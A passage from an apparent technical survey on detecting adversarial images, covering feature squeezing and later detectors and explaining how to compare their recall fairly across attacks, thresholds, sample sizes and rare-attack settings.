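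Because the detector takes the maximum score, it raises the alarm if any one squeezer's score exceeds the threshold. Xu and colleagues chose this rule because they expected different squeezers to work on different perturbations, and the operator doesn't know which attack to expect. They also note the drawback that the maximum for an ordinary picture comes from whichever squeezer damaged it most.

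### A threshold from ordinary pictures alone

To set the threshold, the operator runs ordinary pictures through the detector and picks a value that no more than 5% of their scores exceed. This requires no adversarial examples, unlike training SRM or the probes in the previous section. Once in use, however, the detector has to run the classifier on every incoming picture and again on each squeezed copy.

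The more a squeezer disturbs ordinary pictures, the higher its threshold. On MNIST, the 1-bit squeezer's threshold was only 0.0005, because turning a digit black and white hardly affects the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the same squeezer leaves only eight colours, which raised its threshold to 1.9997. Almost no score can exceed that, so the squeezer caught 1.3% of adversarial examples.

These are Xu and colleagues' 2017 results for some of their CIFAR-10 squeezers. The two C&W columns are for next-class targets, and the last column covers all eleven attacks:

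| Squeezer | Threshold | Recall on C&W, L2 version | Recall on C&W, L0 version | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 5 bits | 0.3301 | 80.9% | 9.6% | 30.9% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.7930 | 93.6% | 19.2% | 44.6% |
| 2 × 2 median | 1.1296 | 97.9% | 98.1% | 83.6% |
| 3 × 3 median | 1.9431 | 68.1% | 75.0% | 48.6% |
| Non-local means (13-3-2) | 0.2910 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 49.0% |
| 5 bits, 2 × 2 median and 13-3-2 together | 1.1402 | 100% | 98.1% | 84.5% |

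### Why the squeezers catch different attacks

The L2 version of C&W makes small changes to most of the picture, and all of these squeezers catch a good share of its examples. The L0 version changes about 2% of the pixels, but by large amounts. Rounding can't undo these changes, because a pixel moved from black to white stays white. A median filter can remove such a pixel when most of the pixels around it are unchanged.

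The same difference appears on MNIST. The 1-bit squeezer caught 56% of C&W L0 examples with a next-class target, while 3 × 3 median smoothing caught 89%. With FGSM, the 1-bit squeezer caught every example, while 3 × 3 smoothing caught only 38.5%. A joint detector that combined the 1-bit squeezer with 2 × 2 median smoothing caught 91% of the L0 examples and all of the FGSM ones.

The benefit of combining squeezers depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the best single squeezer had an overall recall of 90.3%, and the joint detector had 98.2%. On ImageNet, recall rose from 81.6% to 85.9%. On CIFAR-10, adding two squeezers to the 2 × 2 median raised recall by less than one percentage point, and each added squeezer requires another run of the classifier.

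The best joint detector for ImageNet included 5-bit rounding rather than 3-bit, even though 5-bit rounding alone caught only 60.6% of adversarial examples and 3-bit rounding alone caught 75.1%. This is probably because all the squeezers in a joint detector share one threshold. The 3-bit squeezer needs a threshold of 1.44 to keep its false alarms down, which would make the other squeezers less sensitive, while the 5-bit squeezer needs only 0.35. Xu and colleagues suggest that separate thresholds might work better.

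### Overall results in 2017

| Dataset | Squeezers | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 bit, 2 × 2 median | 98.15% | 3.98% | 99.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means (13-3-2) | 84.53% | 4.93% | 95.74% |
| ImageNet | 5 bits, 2 × 2 median, non-local means (11-3-4) | 85.94% | 8.33% | 94.24% |

The ImageNet detector flagged clearly more than the intended 5% of ordinary photographs, so its recall would be lower at the intended rate. Xu and colleagues set the threshold on half of their 900 ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested it on the rest. A threshold set on so few photographs can easily miss the intended rate.

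A second reason to treat these recall figures as slightly optimistic is that Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that detected the most attacks. The choice of squeezers therefore depended on adversarial examples, although the threshold came from ordinary pictures alone. Most of the misses on colour pictures were FGSM and BIM examples.

Recall here covers only attacks that fooled the classifier. The detectors also flagged 20% to 25% of failed attempts, which could help an operator notice an attacker who is still experimenting.

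### Learning the rule instead of fixing it

Using only the maximum score discards a lot of information. At a threshold of 1.1402, a picture with three scores of 1.0 doesn't trigger an alarm, while one with scores of 1.2, 0 and 0 does, even though the second isn't clearly more suspicious. Later researchers kept the squeezed copies but trained a classifier to judge the differences.

The simplest replacement is logistic regression, which Rounds and colleagues used in *Probing for Artifacts* in 2020. Like Feinman and colleagues' detector, it decides using a weighted sum, in this case of the squeezing scores. Several moderate scores can then add up to an alarm, and a squeezer that often changes the model's response to ordinary pictures can get a low weight. Rounds and colleagues suggest that this improves on feature squeezing, and they compared their probes with it. Like SRM, though, logistic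 regression has to train on adversarial examples.

*HAWKEYE*, an anonymous manuscript from about 2020, drops the L1 distance, which measures how much probability moved but not which classes gained or lost it. HAWKEYE rounds the picture's colours, runs both versions through the network, and subtracts one list of raw class scores from the other. It then passes the whole list of differences to a small classifier, either a four-layer neural network or a Gaussian Bayes model.

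The Gaussian model is easier to interpret. It learns the average and spread of the differences for ordinary pictures and for adversarial ones, then checks which of the two distributions a new list fits better. On MNIST, the averages did not clearly differ, but the spread was much larger for adversarial examples, by an amount that varied by class. A single threshold on the total can't use that pattern. The Gaussian model can work with as few as 100 adversarial examples, while the neural network needs about 1,000 for its false positive rate to fall below 5%.

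HAWKEYE also changes how detectors vote. Feature squeezing raises the alarm if any squeezer objects, which is an OR rule, while HAWKEYE combines two detectors with different rounding steps and requires both to object, which is an AND rule. Suppose that each detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%, and that their errors are independent:

- Under the AND rule, recall is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% and the false positive rate is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.
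- Under the OR rule, recall is 1 − 0.05² = 99.75% and the false positive rate is 1 − 0.90² = 19%.

The AND rule is attractive only if both detectors have high recall. If each has a recall of 70%, the AND rule would catch 49% of adversarial examples and the OR rule would catch 91%. *HAWKEYE* recommends switching to OR when individual recall is below about 75%.

With a single detector, HAWKEYE's main reported false positive rates were 1% on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), 11% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet, with recall above 90%. With two detectors and the AND rule, these rates fell to 0.4%, 7.3% and 2.1%, and recall often stayed above 85%. C&W attacks remained difficult to detect on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where the manuscript describes the single detector's false positive rate as unacceptably high.

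These reductions are useful but much smaller than they would be if the detectors' errors were independent. Two CIFAR-10 detectors that each flagged 11% of ordinary pictures independently would both flag only 1.2% of them, not the observed 7.3%. The manuscript describes the detectors' errors as relatively independent, but the results suggest that the detectors often raise false alarms on the same pictures.

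The comparison with feature squeezing is also less favourable to HAWKEYE than it looks. The manuscript reports a false positive rate of 21.3% for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, but it tested a variant that used raw class scores instead of probabilities, and only rounding as a squeezer. Xu and colleagues had found rounding much weaker than median smoothing on that dataset. (*HAWKEYE* reports the opposite, that blurring did far worse than rounding, and leaves those results out.)

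HAWKEYE transferred between attacks to some extent. On FashionMNIST, a detector trained on FGSM caught more than 90% of PGD and C&W examples in many settings. In one setting, however, recall dropped almost to zero because one of the two detectors failed, and the AND rule raises an alarm only when both detectors flag the input.

### Nine transformations and a small network

In *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) combined a wider range of changes to the picture. Their detector, AdvJudge, adds noise to the picture, smooths it, rounds its colours, removes fine detail with a frequency filter, and shifts, flips, rotates, shears and rescales it. Some of these changes move pixels rather than remove detail, so they aren't strictly squeezers, but AdvJudge compares the answers in the same way.

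AdvJudge measures each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the L1 distance:

D = Σ p(x)ᵢ · log( p(x)ᵢ / p(x_t)ᵢ )

Here x_t is the transformed picture. For the three copies of the dog picture, the divergences would be 0.85, 0.01 and 0.23, which is the same order as before. Unlike the L1 distance, D has no upper limit. A network with four hidden layers of 64 units takes the nine divergences and outputs the probability that the picture is adversarial.

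The tests used ImageNet photographs, the Inception-v3 network, and the C&W, FGSM and BIM attacks. No single transformation did well against all three attacks. Rounding to 4 bits caught every C&W example but only 9% of BIM examples, and it flagged 33% of ordinary pictures. A filter that replaces each pixel with the largest nearby value caught 96% of C&W examples and 88% of BIM examples, and it flagged 21% of ordinary pictures. The settings mattered a great deal, since one kind of added noise caught all the C&W examples and another caught none.

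AdvJudge reached a recall of 94% and a precision of 92%, so 92% of its alarms were correct. With 360 pictures of each kind in the test set, this implies a false positive rate of about 8%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the best single transformation, and its AUROC was 97%, compared with 90%. The gain is considerable, but AdvJudge had trained on the same three attacks used in the test.

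An analysis of the network's decisions found that flipping contributed most to correct alarms and rounding least. The network had also learned to treat a large change under added noise as a sign that a picture was ordinary, which a maximum rule cannot do. This learned response doesn't always help. One C&W example had a divergence of 2.94 under noise, far above the 0.27 threshold that Liu, Zhao and colleagues had set for noise alone. The noise test alone would have caught it, but AdvJudge gave it a 15% probability of being adversarial and did not flag it.

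### Squeezing in 2025 and 2026

Feature squeezing is still used as a baseline. Kaul and colleagues re-tested it in 2026 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, using a single 2 × 2 median squeezer. Its accuracy was 74.4% on PGD, 86.0% on C&W and 82.7% on AutoAttack, a standard bundle of strong attacks. Their own prime-rounding detector scored between 97% and 98% on all three. In 2017, the 2 × 2 median accounted for nearly all of the joint detector's recall on CIFAR-10, so it is probably a fair stand-in for the joint detector.

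Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, examine when comparing answers is worth the extra computation. They apply six mild changes to each picture: rotation, brightness, added noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression. A picture is suspicious if its consistency score is low. This score averages the share of copies that keep the original label with 1 minus the average change in the top class's probability.

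For the dog picture, two of the three copies keep the label, which gives 0.67. The top probability changes from 0.85 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.55, an average change of 0.17, which gives 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. The consistency score is the average of the two, (0.67 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.75. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had average scores between 0.956 and 0.977 on unaltered pictures from that dataset. Unlike the L1 distance, the consistency score compares the top probabilities even when they belong to different classes, so the smoothed copy adds only 0.15 to the total change although its label flipped.

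Kalita and Singh also proved a condition for a label to flip. Let γ be the margin, the gap between the two highest raw class scores, and let Δ be the list of changes that an operation makes to the raw scores. A flip is possible only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖₂

With a margin of 5, for example, the raw scores have to move by at least 3.54 to change the answer. On ordinary pictures, the operations moved the scores by similar amounts whether the classifier was right or wrong, so the answers that changed were mostly those with small margins, which the classifier's confidence already identifies. The consistency score was therefore worse than plain confidence at finding ordinary mistakes, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

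Adversarial examples are different because the attack has corrupted the confidence itself. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks on CIFAR-10 with a static PGD attacker. Each column gives the largest change to any colour value:

| AUROC against PGD | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency score, six operations | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency score, added noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
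| Movement of the last hidden layer | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Plain confidence gets a score below 0.5 because PGD makes the classifier more certain of the wrong answer than it usually is of the right one. The consistency score works far better, but it works less well as the attack gets stronger. This may follow from the flip condition, since a stronger attack can create a larger margin, which makes mild operations less likely to change the label.

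Adding noise alone fails badly, which fits Kalita and Singh's account of why squeezing works. In a separate test on pictures with random noise, blur was the most useful of the six operations. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the answer changes, the noise probably caused the original answer. A change after adding more noise doesn't provide that evidence.

The method in the last row of the table uses the same six operations but measures how far the activations move instead of how much the answer changes. Jonas and Evans had already proposed extending feature squeezing this way in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Defenses Using Internal Layers*, after finding that ordinary and adversarial inputs produce clearly different outputs inside the network. Kalita and Singh's results support the idea, at least for PGD.

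According to *AEGIS* (2026), detectors that transform the input now also measure instability by entropy, the variance of the predictions and disagreement between labels. *AEGIS* argues that most still rely on just a few such measures and ignore what the picture shows, so they can miss alterations that fit the scene.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also compares outputs, but without a squeezed copy. It runs the same picture through two models that perform different tasks and checks whether their outputs are consistent. The AUROC was above 85% for every pair of models and above 95% for most. Pairs with similar architectures worked best, because an attack on one model also disturbed the other in a way that made their outputs disagree.

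## How is recall compared fairly from one attack to the next?

In 2018, SRM caught 97.9% of FGSM examples made from ImageNet photographs. A year earlier, feature squeezing caught 43.4% of FGSM examples from the same collection, with the same shift of about two grey levels. These results don't show that SRM is twice as good, because Liu and colleagues trained SRM on FGSM examples, while Xu and colleagues set their threshold using only ordinary pictures. The two tests also didn't fix the same false positive rate, and the squeezing result comes from only about 50 pictures.

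A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Start with pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and run every attack on them.
2. Save the results as ordinary image files, and keep those that still fool the classifier.
3. Choose one false positive rate, and use separate clean pictures to set every detector's threshold to it.
4. Report recall for each attack, including the worst result.

Wan and Yang (2026) come close to this procedure in *VoteAlign*. They attack CLIP, used as an ImageNet classifier, on 5,000 images, changing each colour value by at most 3/255. All the detectors receive the same saved attack images. They set each threshold using 50,000 clean images, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.1%, and then check that rate on another 100,000.

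| Detector | Clean pictures flagged | PGD, 40 steps | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.079% | 21.5% | 35.8% | 34.8% | 36.6% |
| GeoLID | 0.096% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 12.6% | 26.7% |
| TTP | 0.089% | 95.6% | 99.8% | 59.1% | 99.6% |
| VoteAlign | 0.027% | 99.97% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |

The two APGD attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and each maximises a different loss. GeoLID combines scores from several layers of the network, and TTP compares CLIP's responses before and after padding the image. VoteAlign uses CLIP's activations and flags an image only if two separate tests agree.

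The comparison still gives VoteAlign the advantage of more training data. Its scoring networks were trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and PGD pictures, while GeoLID's were trained on 256 pairs, and TTP and feature squeezing used none.

### Which examples count?

Attacks often fail. In the 2017 tests, FGSM fooled the MNIST classifier on 46% of pictures and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 85%. A failed example usually leaves the classifier's answer nearly unchanged, so a squeezing-based detector has little to detect. At a false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST, feature squeezing caught 78.8% of successful examples but 69.1% of all examples. Counting failures in recall can therefore make a weak attack seem hard to detect.

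The definition of success also affects the comparison. For targeted attacks, Xu and colleagues count a picture as a success only if it receives the label the attacker wanted. When JSMA targeted the class that the MNIST classifier rated least likely, it succeeded on 48% of pictures, and the classifier was still correct on 40%. The remaining 12% got a different wrong label, which might be just as harmful to a user.

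*KoALA* (2025) uses a broader definition of a true positive, which includes any attacked picture that the detector flags or the classifier still labels correctly. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks fail and the detector flags 30 of the 60 that succeed. Recall on successful examples is 50%, but under KoALA's definition it is 70%. The second figure is a reasonable measure of how well the classifier and detector work together, but it isn't comparable with the recall of a detector alone.

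What counts as a flag can make an even larger difference. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a system that detects malicious instructions in text and can either deny an input or refer it. Depending on which of these decisions count as a flag, the same run has either 94.77% recall with an 11.70% false positive rate or 0.80% recall with a 1.51% false positive rate.

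### Saving the picture first

Converting a picture to the 256 colour levels of an ordinary file can undo an attack. In the *Supplementary Information* to *Probing for Artifacts*, it did so for all but 2 of the 993 standard DeepFool examples, and the converted picture was often identical to the original.

If a researcher skips the conversion, recall on DeepFool is measured on an attack that mostly stops working once the pictures are saved to a file. Converting the pictures without checking them again leaves an "adversarial" set in which most pictures don't fool the classifier. Many of them are clean, and a detector loses recall for correctly ignoring them.

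Rounds and colleagues modified DeepFool so that the wrong class had to outscore the original one by a margin. The margin starts at a chosen value and shrinks to zero over 100 steps, so the attack accepts a small margin only if it can't reach a larger one. With a starting margin of 0.01, 903 of 995 examples (91%) remained adversarial after conversion, compared with 991 of 994 with a starting margin of 0.15. The changes were still tiny, averaging 0.11 and 0.16 of a colour level respectively.

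Xu and colleagues also converted their examples to 8 bits, and where possible they chose attack settings that produced confident wrong answers. Their DeepFool examples still succeeded 98% of the time on CIFAR-10. Two papers' DeepFool results can therefore come from quite different images, even when both papers convert them to 8 bits.

### Matching the false positive rate

Lowering a detector's threshold raises both its recall and its false positive rate, so two recall figures are comparable only if the false positive rates are the same. Xu and colleagues matched the rates when they compared feature squeezing with MagNet, Meng and Chen's autoencoder-based detector.

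*MagNet* (2017) sets a strict threshold on MNIST, allowing each of its component detectors to reject at most 0.1% of the clean pictures used for calibration. Xu and colleagues followed its instructions and measured an overall false positive rate of 0.40% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10. They then adjusted their own thresholds to match. These are the results for successful examples:

| Dataset | False positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
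|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98.15% | |
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 84.53% | |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

Without matching, feature squeezing would appear to outperform MagNet on both datasets. With matching, MagNet leads by about 17 percentage points on MNIST, and feature squeezing's lead on CIFAR-10 falls from 34 points to 11.

A stricter threshold reduces recall more for some attacks than for others. In 2020, Rounds and colleagues tested their largest Xception probe at several false positive rates. When the rate fell from 20% to 1%, recall fell from 100% to 92% on FGSM, from 75% to 46% on C&W, and from 65% to 18% on DeepFool. A difference in false positive rate that hardly affects recall on FGSM could therefore decide the comparison on DeepFool.

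Recent work still compares detectors at different false positive rates. Kaul and colleagues set thresholds for a 20% false positive rate with feature squeezing and 15% with MagNet and the Mahalanobis detector. If half of the test pictures are clean, a detector that flags 20% of them can't exceed 90% accuracy, even if it catches every attack. On PGD, the prime-rounding detector's precision of 97% and recall of 98% imply a false positive rate of only about 3%.

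Their detector is probably better, since its AUROC on PGD is 0.99, compared with 0.69 for feature squeezing, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. But part of the gap in accuracy comes from the choice of thresholds.

Recall should be compared at the same actual false positive rate, not just the same intended one. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a detector that seemed robust when its threshold was set on the same pictures used to fit it, but its actual false positive rate was 77%. A detector that measures distance from known pictures usually gives those pictures unusually small distances, so a threshold based on them can be far too strict for new ones.

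Wan and Yang set the threshold on separate clean pictures and allow for the chance that those pictures are unrepresentative. With 50,000 pictures and a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the obvious threshold is one that 50 of the scores exceed. Their rule sets a higher threshold, which only 38 exceed. If future clean pictures come from the same source, the chance that the actual false-positive rate is above 0.1% is at most 5%.

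### How many pictures are enough?

Xu and colleagues used 100 original pictures per dataset and kept about half of the resulting examples for testing. On CIFAR-10, the best single squeezer detected 18.75% of successful FGSM examples, and the joint detector detected 20.8%. These percentages are consistent with 9 and 10 examples out of 48, so the apparent benefit of adding two squeezers is one more detected example.

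The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 32% for 9 out of 48, and about 12% to 34% for 10 out of 48. Xu and colleagues give neither the counts nor the intervals. Both were calculated separately from their percentages, using Wilson's formula for the intervals. The data support the claim that feature squeezing misses most FGSM examples on CIFAR-10, but they can't show whether the joint detector catches more of them.

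Pooling results across attacks gives a larger sample, but eleven attacks on the same 100 pictures aren't 1,100 independent tests, because a picture unusually close to a class boundary can affect the results for every attack.

The number of clean pictures matters too. The false positive rates in the MagNet comparison are consistent with 2 false alarms among about 500 MNIST pictures and 7 among about 550 CIFAR-10 pictures. By the same formula, the true rates could be from 0.1% to 1.4% on MNIST and from 0.6% to 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Testing both detectors on the same clean pictures helps the comparison, but an operator can't tell from the result exactly how many false alarms to expect.

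Larger tests give much narrower ranges. In Wan and Yang's comparison, TTP's recall was 95.56% on 3,066 successful PGD examples, which gives an interval of about 94.8% to 96.2%. VoteAlign raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean pictures, which gives an upper limit of 0.037% for its false positive rate. In a smaller test on 2,000 photographs of food, it raised no false alarms, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15%.

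In a more extreme example, *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence* has data on 31 attack types, 15 of which contain a single record, so recall on each of those 15 can only be 0% or 100%. For such cases, *MechAudit-40* (2026), which sets out tests for detecting attacks on language models, has the useful rule that researchers should report recall at a 0.1% false positive rate only if they have enough harmless inputs to measure that rate.

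### What do summary scores hide?

*Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) used AUROC because accuracy depends on the threshold, and different users will want different thresholds. It also noted that AUROC is less suitable when one class is much rarer than the other. AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, including rates too high for any operator to accept, so the range from 0% to 1% contributes at most one hundredth of the area.

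Suppose detector A gives 80% of adversarial examples higher scores than any clean picture, and scores the rest no differently from clean pictures. Detector B ranks every adversarial example above 90% of clean pictures but below the other 10%. Both have an AUROC of 90%. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 80% of adversarial examples and B catches none.

This can happen with real detectors. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) found one with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written text at a 1% false positive rate. Papers still use different measures in 2026. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, mainly uses AUROC, while *MechAudit-40* uses recall at a 1% false positive rate and a measure based on precision.

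Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean inputs the detector doesn't flag. A score of 90% could come from 80% recall with no false alarms, or from 100% recall with false alarms on 20% of clean inputs.

Reporting several measures can also expose mistakes. For the Square attack, which needs no access to the classifier's internals, Kaul and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis detector has 89% recall and 88% precision. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, this implies a false positive rate of about 12%. Any ROC curve through that point has an area under it of at least 0.89 × 0.88, or about 0.78. But they report an AUROC of 0.55, so the figures can't all come from the same scores on the same test.

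Average recall depends on which attacks the researchers include. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues' overall recall of 84.5% combines results ranging from 20.8% on FGSM to 100% on the C&W L2 attack. Their eleven attacks include two versions of each targeted attack but only one each of FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, the three with the lowest recall. Giving each of the seven underlying attacks equal weight would lower the average to about 77%.

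An attacker is free to use only the attack that works best. FGSM was also the fastest of the seven, taking 0.02 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, while the L0 version of C&W took at least 367 seconds. TTP has a similar weakness. Its recall averages 90.6% over Wan and Yang's five attacks, but it misses 41% of APGD-DLR examples.

### Two ways to define the worst case

The simplest worst-case score is the lowest recall on any one attack. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter score. Each picture is attacked in several ways, failed attempts are discarded, and the picture counts as detected only if the detector catches every remaining version. A detector that catches each of five attacks 90% of the time has a lowest recall of 90%, but if its misses are independent across attacks, it catches all five versions of a picture only 59% of the time.

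Granese and colleagues also vary what the attacks try to maximise. Most attacks raise the classifier's error on the correct label, but an attack can instead maximise Gini impurity, which is highest when the classifier is most uncertain. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited by the sum of their absolute changes, feature squeezing had an average AUROC of 92.8% against the usual objective and 73.5% against the Gini one. It scored 75.4% when it had to catch every version.

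The detector scored higher on catching every version of a picture than on catching the Gini version alone because the two scores cover different pictures. If the Gini attack fails on a picture but the other attacks succeed, the picture is left out of the Gini score but still counts in the combined score, which rises if the detector catches the other versions.

The combined score also depends on the number of attacks. Granese and colleagues ran more kinds of attack together under the L∞ limit than under the other limits, which gave detectors more chances to miss one. Adding an attack can lower the combined score even if the detector stays the same, so these scores are comparable only between detectors tested on the same set of attacks.

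### Training on the attack used in the test

As SRM's poor transfer between attacks suggests, training on the attack used in the test can inflate recall. Granese and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset of 600 points in two classes. The usual attack pushes points across the boundary into the other class, while the Gini attack gathers them near the boundary. A detector trained on the usual attack had an accuracy of 71% on that attack and 62% on the Gini attack. A detector trained on the Gini attack had an accuracy of 87% on that attack and 63% on the usual one. Training on both gave 79.8% on the Gini attack and 66.3% on the usual one.

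They then trained several published detectors on PGD with one perturbation size and tested them on a wide range of attacks. In 2017, Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout had reached an AUROC of 85.5% on CIFAR-10 when trained and tested on the same attacks. In the 2022 test, it averaged between 65% and 72% against attacks with the usual objective, depending on how the attack limited its perturbations. When it had to catch every version of a picture, it averaged 53%, slightly better than guessing. The networks and clean pictures also differed between the two tests, so not all of the drop comes from unfamiliar attacks.

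Recall comparisons are fairer when results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks are reported separately. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for a detector that uses the activations of vision-language models. One test uses the same dataset for fitting and evaluation, another changes the dataset, and a third changes the attack. All three use a threshold set for a 2% false positive rate on clean images.

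### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain equal numbers of clean and adversarial pictures, as the sparse-autoencoder study's does. In use, most inputs are likely to be ordinary, and even a small false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

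precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Among 10,000 inputs, it will catch the attack 95% of the time and raise about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 500 is real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, the same detector would have 95% precision.

Lowering the false positive rate helps much more than raising recall. With perfect recall, the detector would still raise about 500 false alarms for each real one. With recall fixed at 95%, these are the results for lower false positive rates:

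| False positive rate | False alarms per 10,000 inputs | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1% | 100 | about 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.027% | 2.7 | about 1 in 4 |

*MechAudit-40* therefore requires researchers who make claims about practical use to report false positives per 10,000 harmless inputs and precision at the attack rate they expect. Xu and colleagues reasoned similarly in 2017 when they chose a threshold by its false positive rate instead of its accuracy. Their 5% limit would still be too high for many systems.

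A stricter limit on false alarms means missing more attacks. In Wan and Yang's test, feature squeezing flagged 0.079% of clean pictures but caught only 21.5% of the 40-step PGD examples. With one such attack per 10,000 inputs, about one alarm in 38 would be real.

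## Which attacks does each kind catch?

On ImageNet photographs, the two kinds of detector did best on different attacks. In 2020, the largest probe that Rounds and colleagues attached to the network Xception caught 98% of FGSM examples at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 58% of C&W examples and 40% of DeepFool examples. In 2017, Xu and colleagues had found the reverse pattern for feature squeezing, which caught 43% of FGSM examples, its lowest recall, but 79% of DeepFool examples and more than 90% of C&W examples.

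The table lists these results alongside those of two studies from 2021. The C&W figures are for the L2 version of the attack, except in the last two rows, which use the L∞ version. NSS is a detector that uses pixel statistics.

| Study | Detector | Dataset and classifier | Measure | False positive rate | FGSM | BIM or PGD | DeepFool | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds and colleagues, 2020 | Probes | ImageNet, Xception | Recall | 1% | 92% | – | 18% | 46% |
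| Rounds and colleagues, 2020 | Probes | ImageNet, Xception | Recall | 5% | 98% | – | 40% | 58% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2017 | Three squeezers | ImageNet, MobileNet | Recall | 8.3% | 43% | 64% (BIM) | 79% | 91.5% (next class), 100% (least likely class) |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | SRM | ImageNet, ResNet-34 | Accuracy | not given | – | 99.7% (PGD) | – | 87% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2021 | Squeezing | ImageNet, ResNet-34 | Accuracy | not given | – | 96% (PGD) | – | 55% |
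| Aldahdooh and colleagues, 2021 | NSS | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Recall | 6.6% | 88% | 57% (PGD) | 50% | 27% |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, 2021 | Three squeezers | CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Recall | 5.1% | 29% | 8% (PGD) | 39% | 56% |

The difference in false positive rates doesn't explain the contrast between the first two studies. At a 10% false positive rate, which is more lenient than the squeezing test's, the probe still caught only 65% of C&W examples and 50% of DeepFool examples. At a much stricter 1%, the probe's recall on FGSM examples was still more than twice that of squeezing.

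The difference between the two sets of adversarial examples is a bigger problem for the comparison. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce confident wrong answers and gave C&W a target class. Rounds and colleagues set C&W to give the wrong class a lead of only 0.1 in raw class score, so their examples lie just past the decision boundary. A detector that catches one set might well miss the other.

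Rounds and colleagues also ran a direct comparison with their logistic-regression version of feature squeezing. In *Probing for Artifacts*, they report higher detection rates than "several alternatives", but that overall statement doesn't show which attacks account for the higher rates.

### A contrary result

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same pictures, with untargeted attacks and a static attacker. These are the accuracies:

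| Attack | ImageNet, squeezing | ImageNet, SRM | Caltech-256, squeezing | Caltech-256, SRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF | 61.3% | 53.4% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| EAD | 54.8% | 74.8% | 52.1% | 83.5% |
| C&W | 55.5% | 87.2% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| DDN | 69.6% | 65.6% | 61.2% | 78.1% |
| PGD | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.8% |

Squeezing was 32 percentage points behind SRM at detecting C&W on ImageNet and 39 behind on Caltech-256, so it does not look like the specialist for that attack. It also did very well on PGD, a close relative of the BIM attack that it had struggled to detect in 2017. Squeezing was clearly ahead only on SF and DDN, and only on ImageNet.

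SRM leads partly because it was trained on the attack used in the test. That training can't explain why squeezing did so much worse on C&W than it did in 2017.

The choice of measure can't explain it either. If half of the test pictures are clean and the detector flags a share f of them, then

recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + f

With an accuracy of 55.5% and a false positive rate of 5%, squeezing's recall on C&W would be about 16%. At the same accuracy, it would have to flag 81% of clean photographs to match the 91.5% recall that Xu and colleagues measured.

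The most likely explanation is the attack's settings. The classifier is the next most plausible reason, because MobileNet and ResNet-34 may react differently to smoothing. But Chen and colleagues used a different network, VGG16, for Caltech-256, and squeezing did about equally badly on C&W with both networks.

### How a hesitant prediction escapes squeezing

Chen and colleagues set C&W's confidence parameter κ to 1, so the attack targeted a one-point lead in raw score for the wrong class. The perturbations had an average L2 of 0.143 on ImageNet, compared with 0.666 for Xu and colleagues' next-class attack. If both papers measured pixels on the same scale, Chen and colleagues' perturbations were less than a quarter the size.

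Squeezing should easily remove such a small change, but the detector can still miss it because it measures how much probability shifts, and a low-confidence prediction has little probability to shift.

Suppose an attack makes a classifier label a cat "dog", and the classifier assigns probability only to these two classes. Squeezing the image restores the right answer, with 0.80 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog". Xu and colleagues used a threshold of 1.2128 for ImageNet.

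| Raw-score lead of "dog" | "Dog" before squeezing | "Dog" after squeezing | Score | Alarm? | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.56 | yes | 1.96 |
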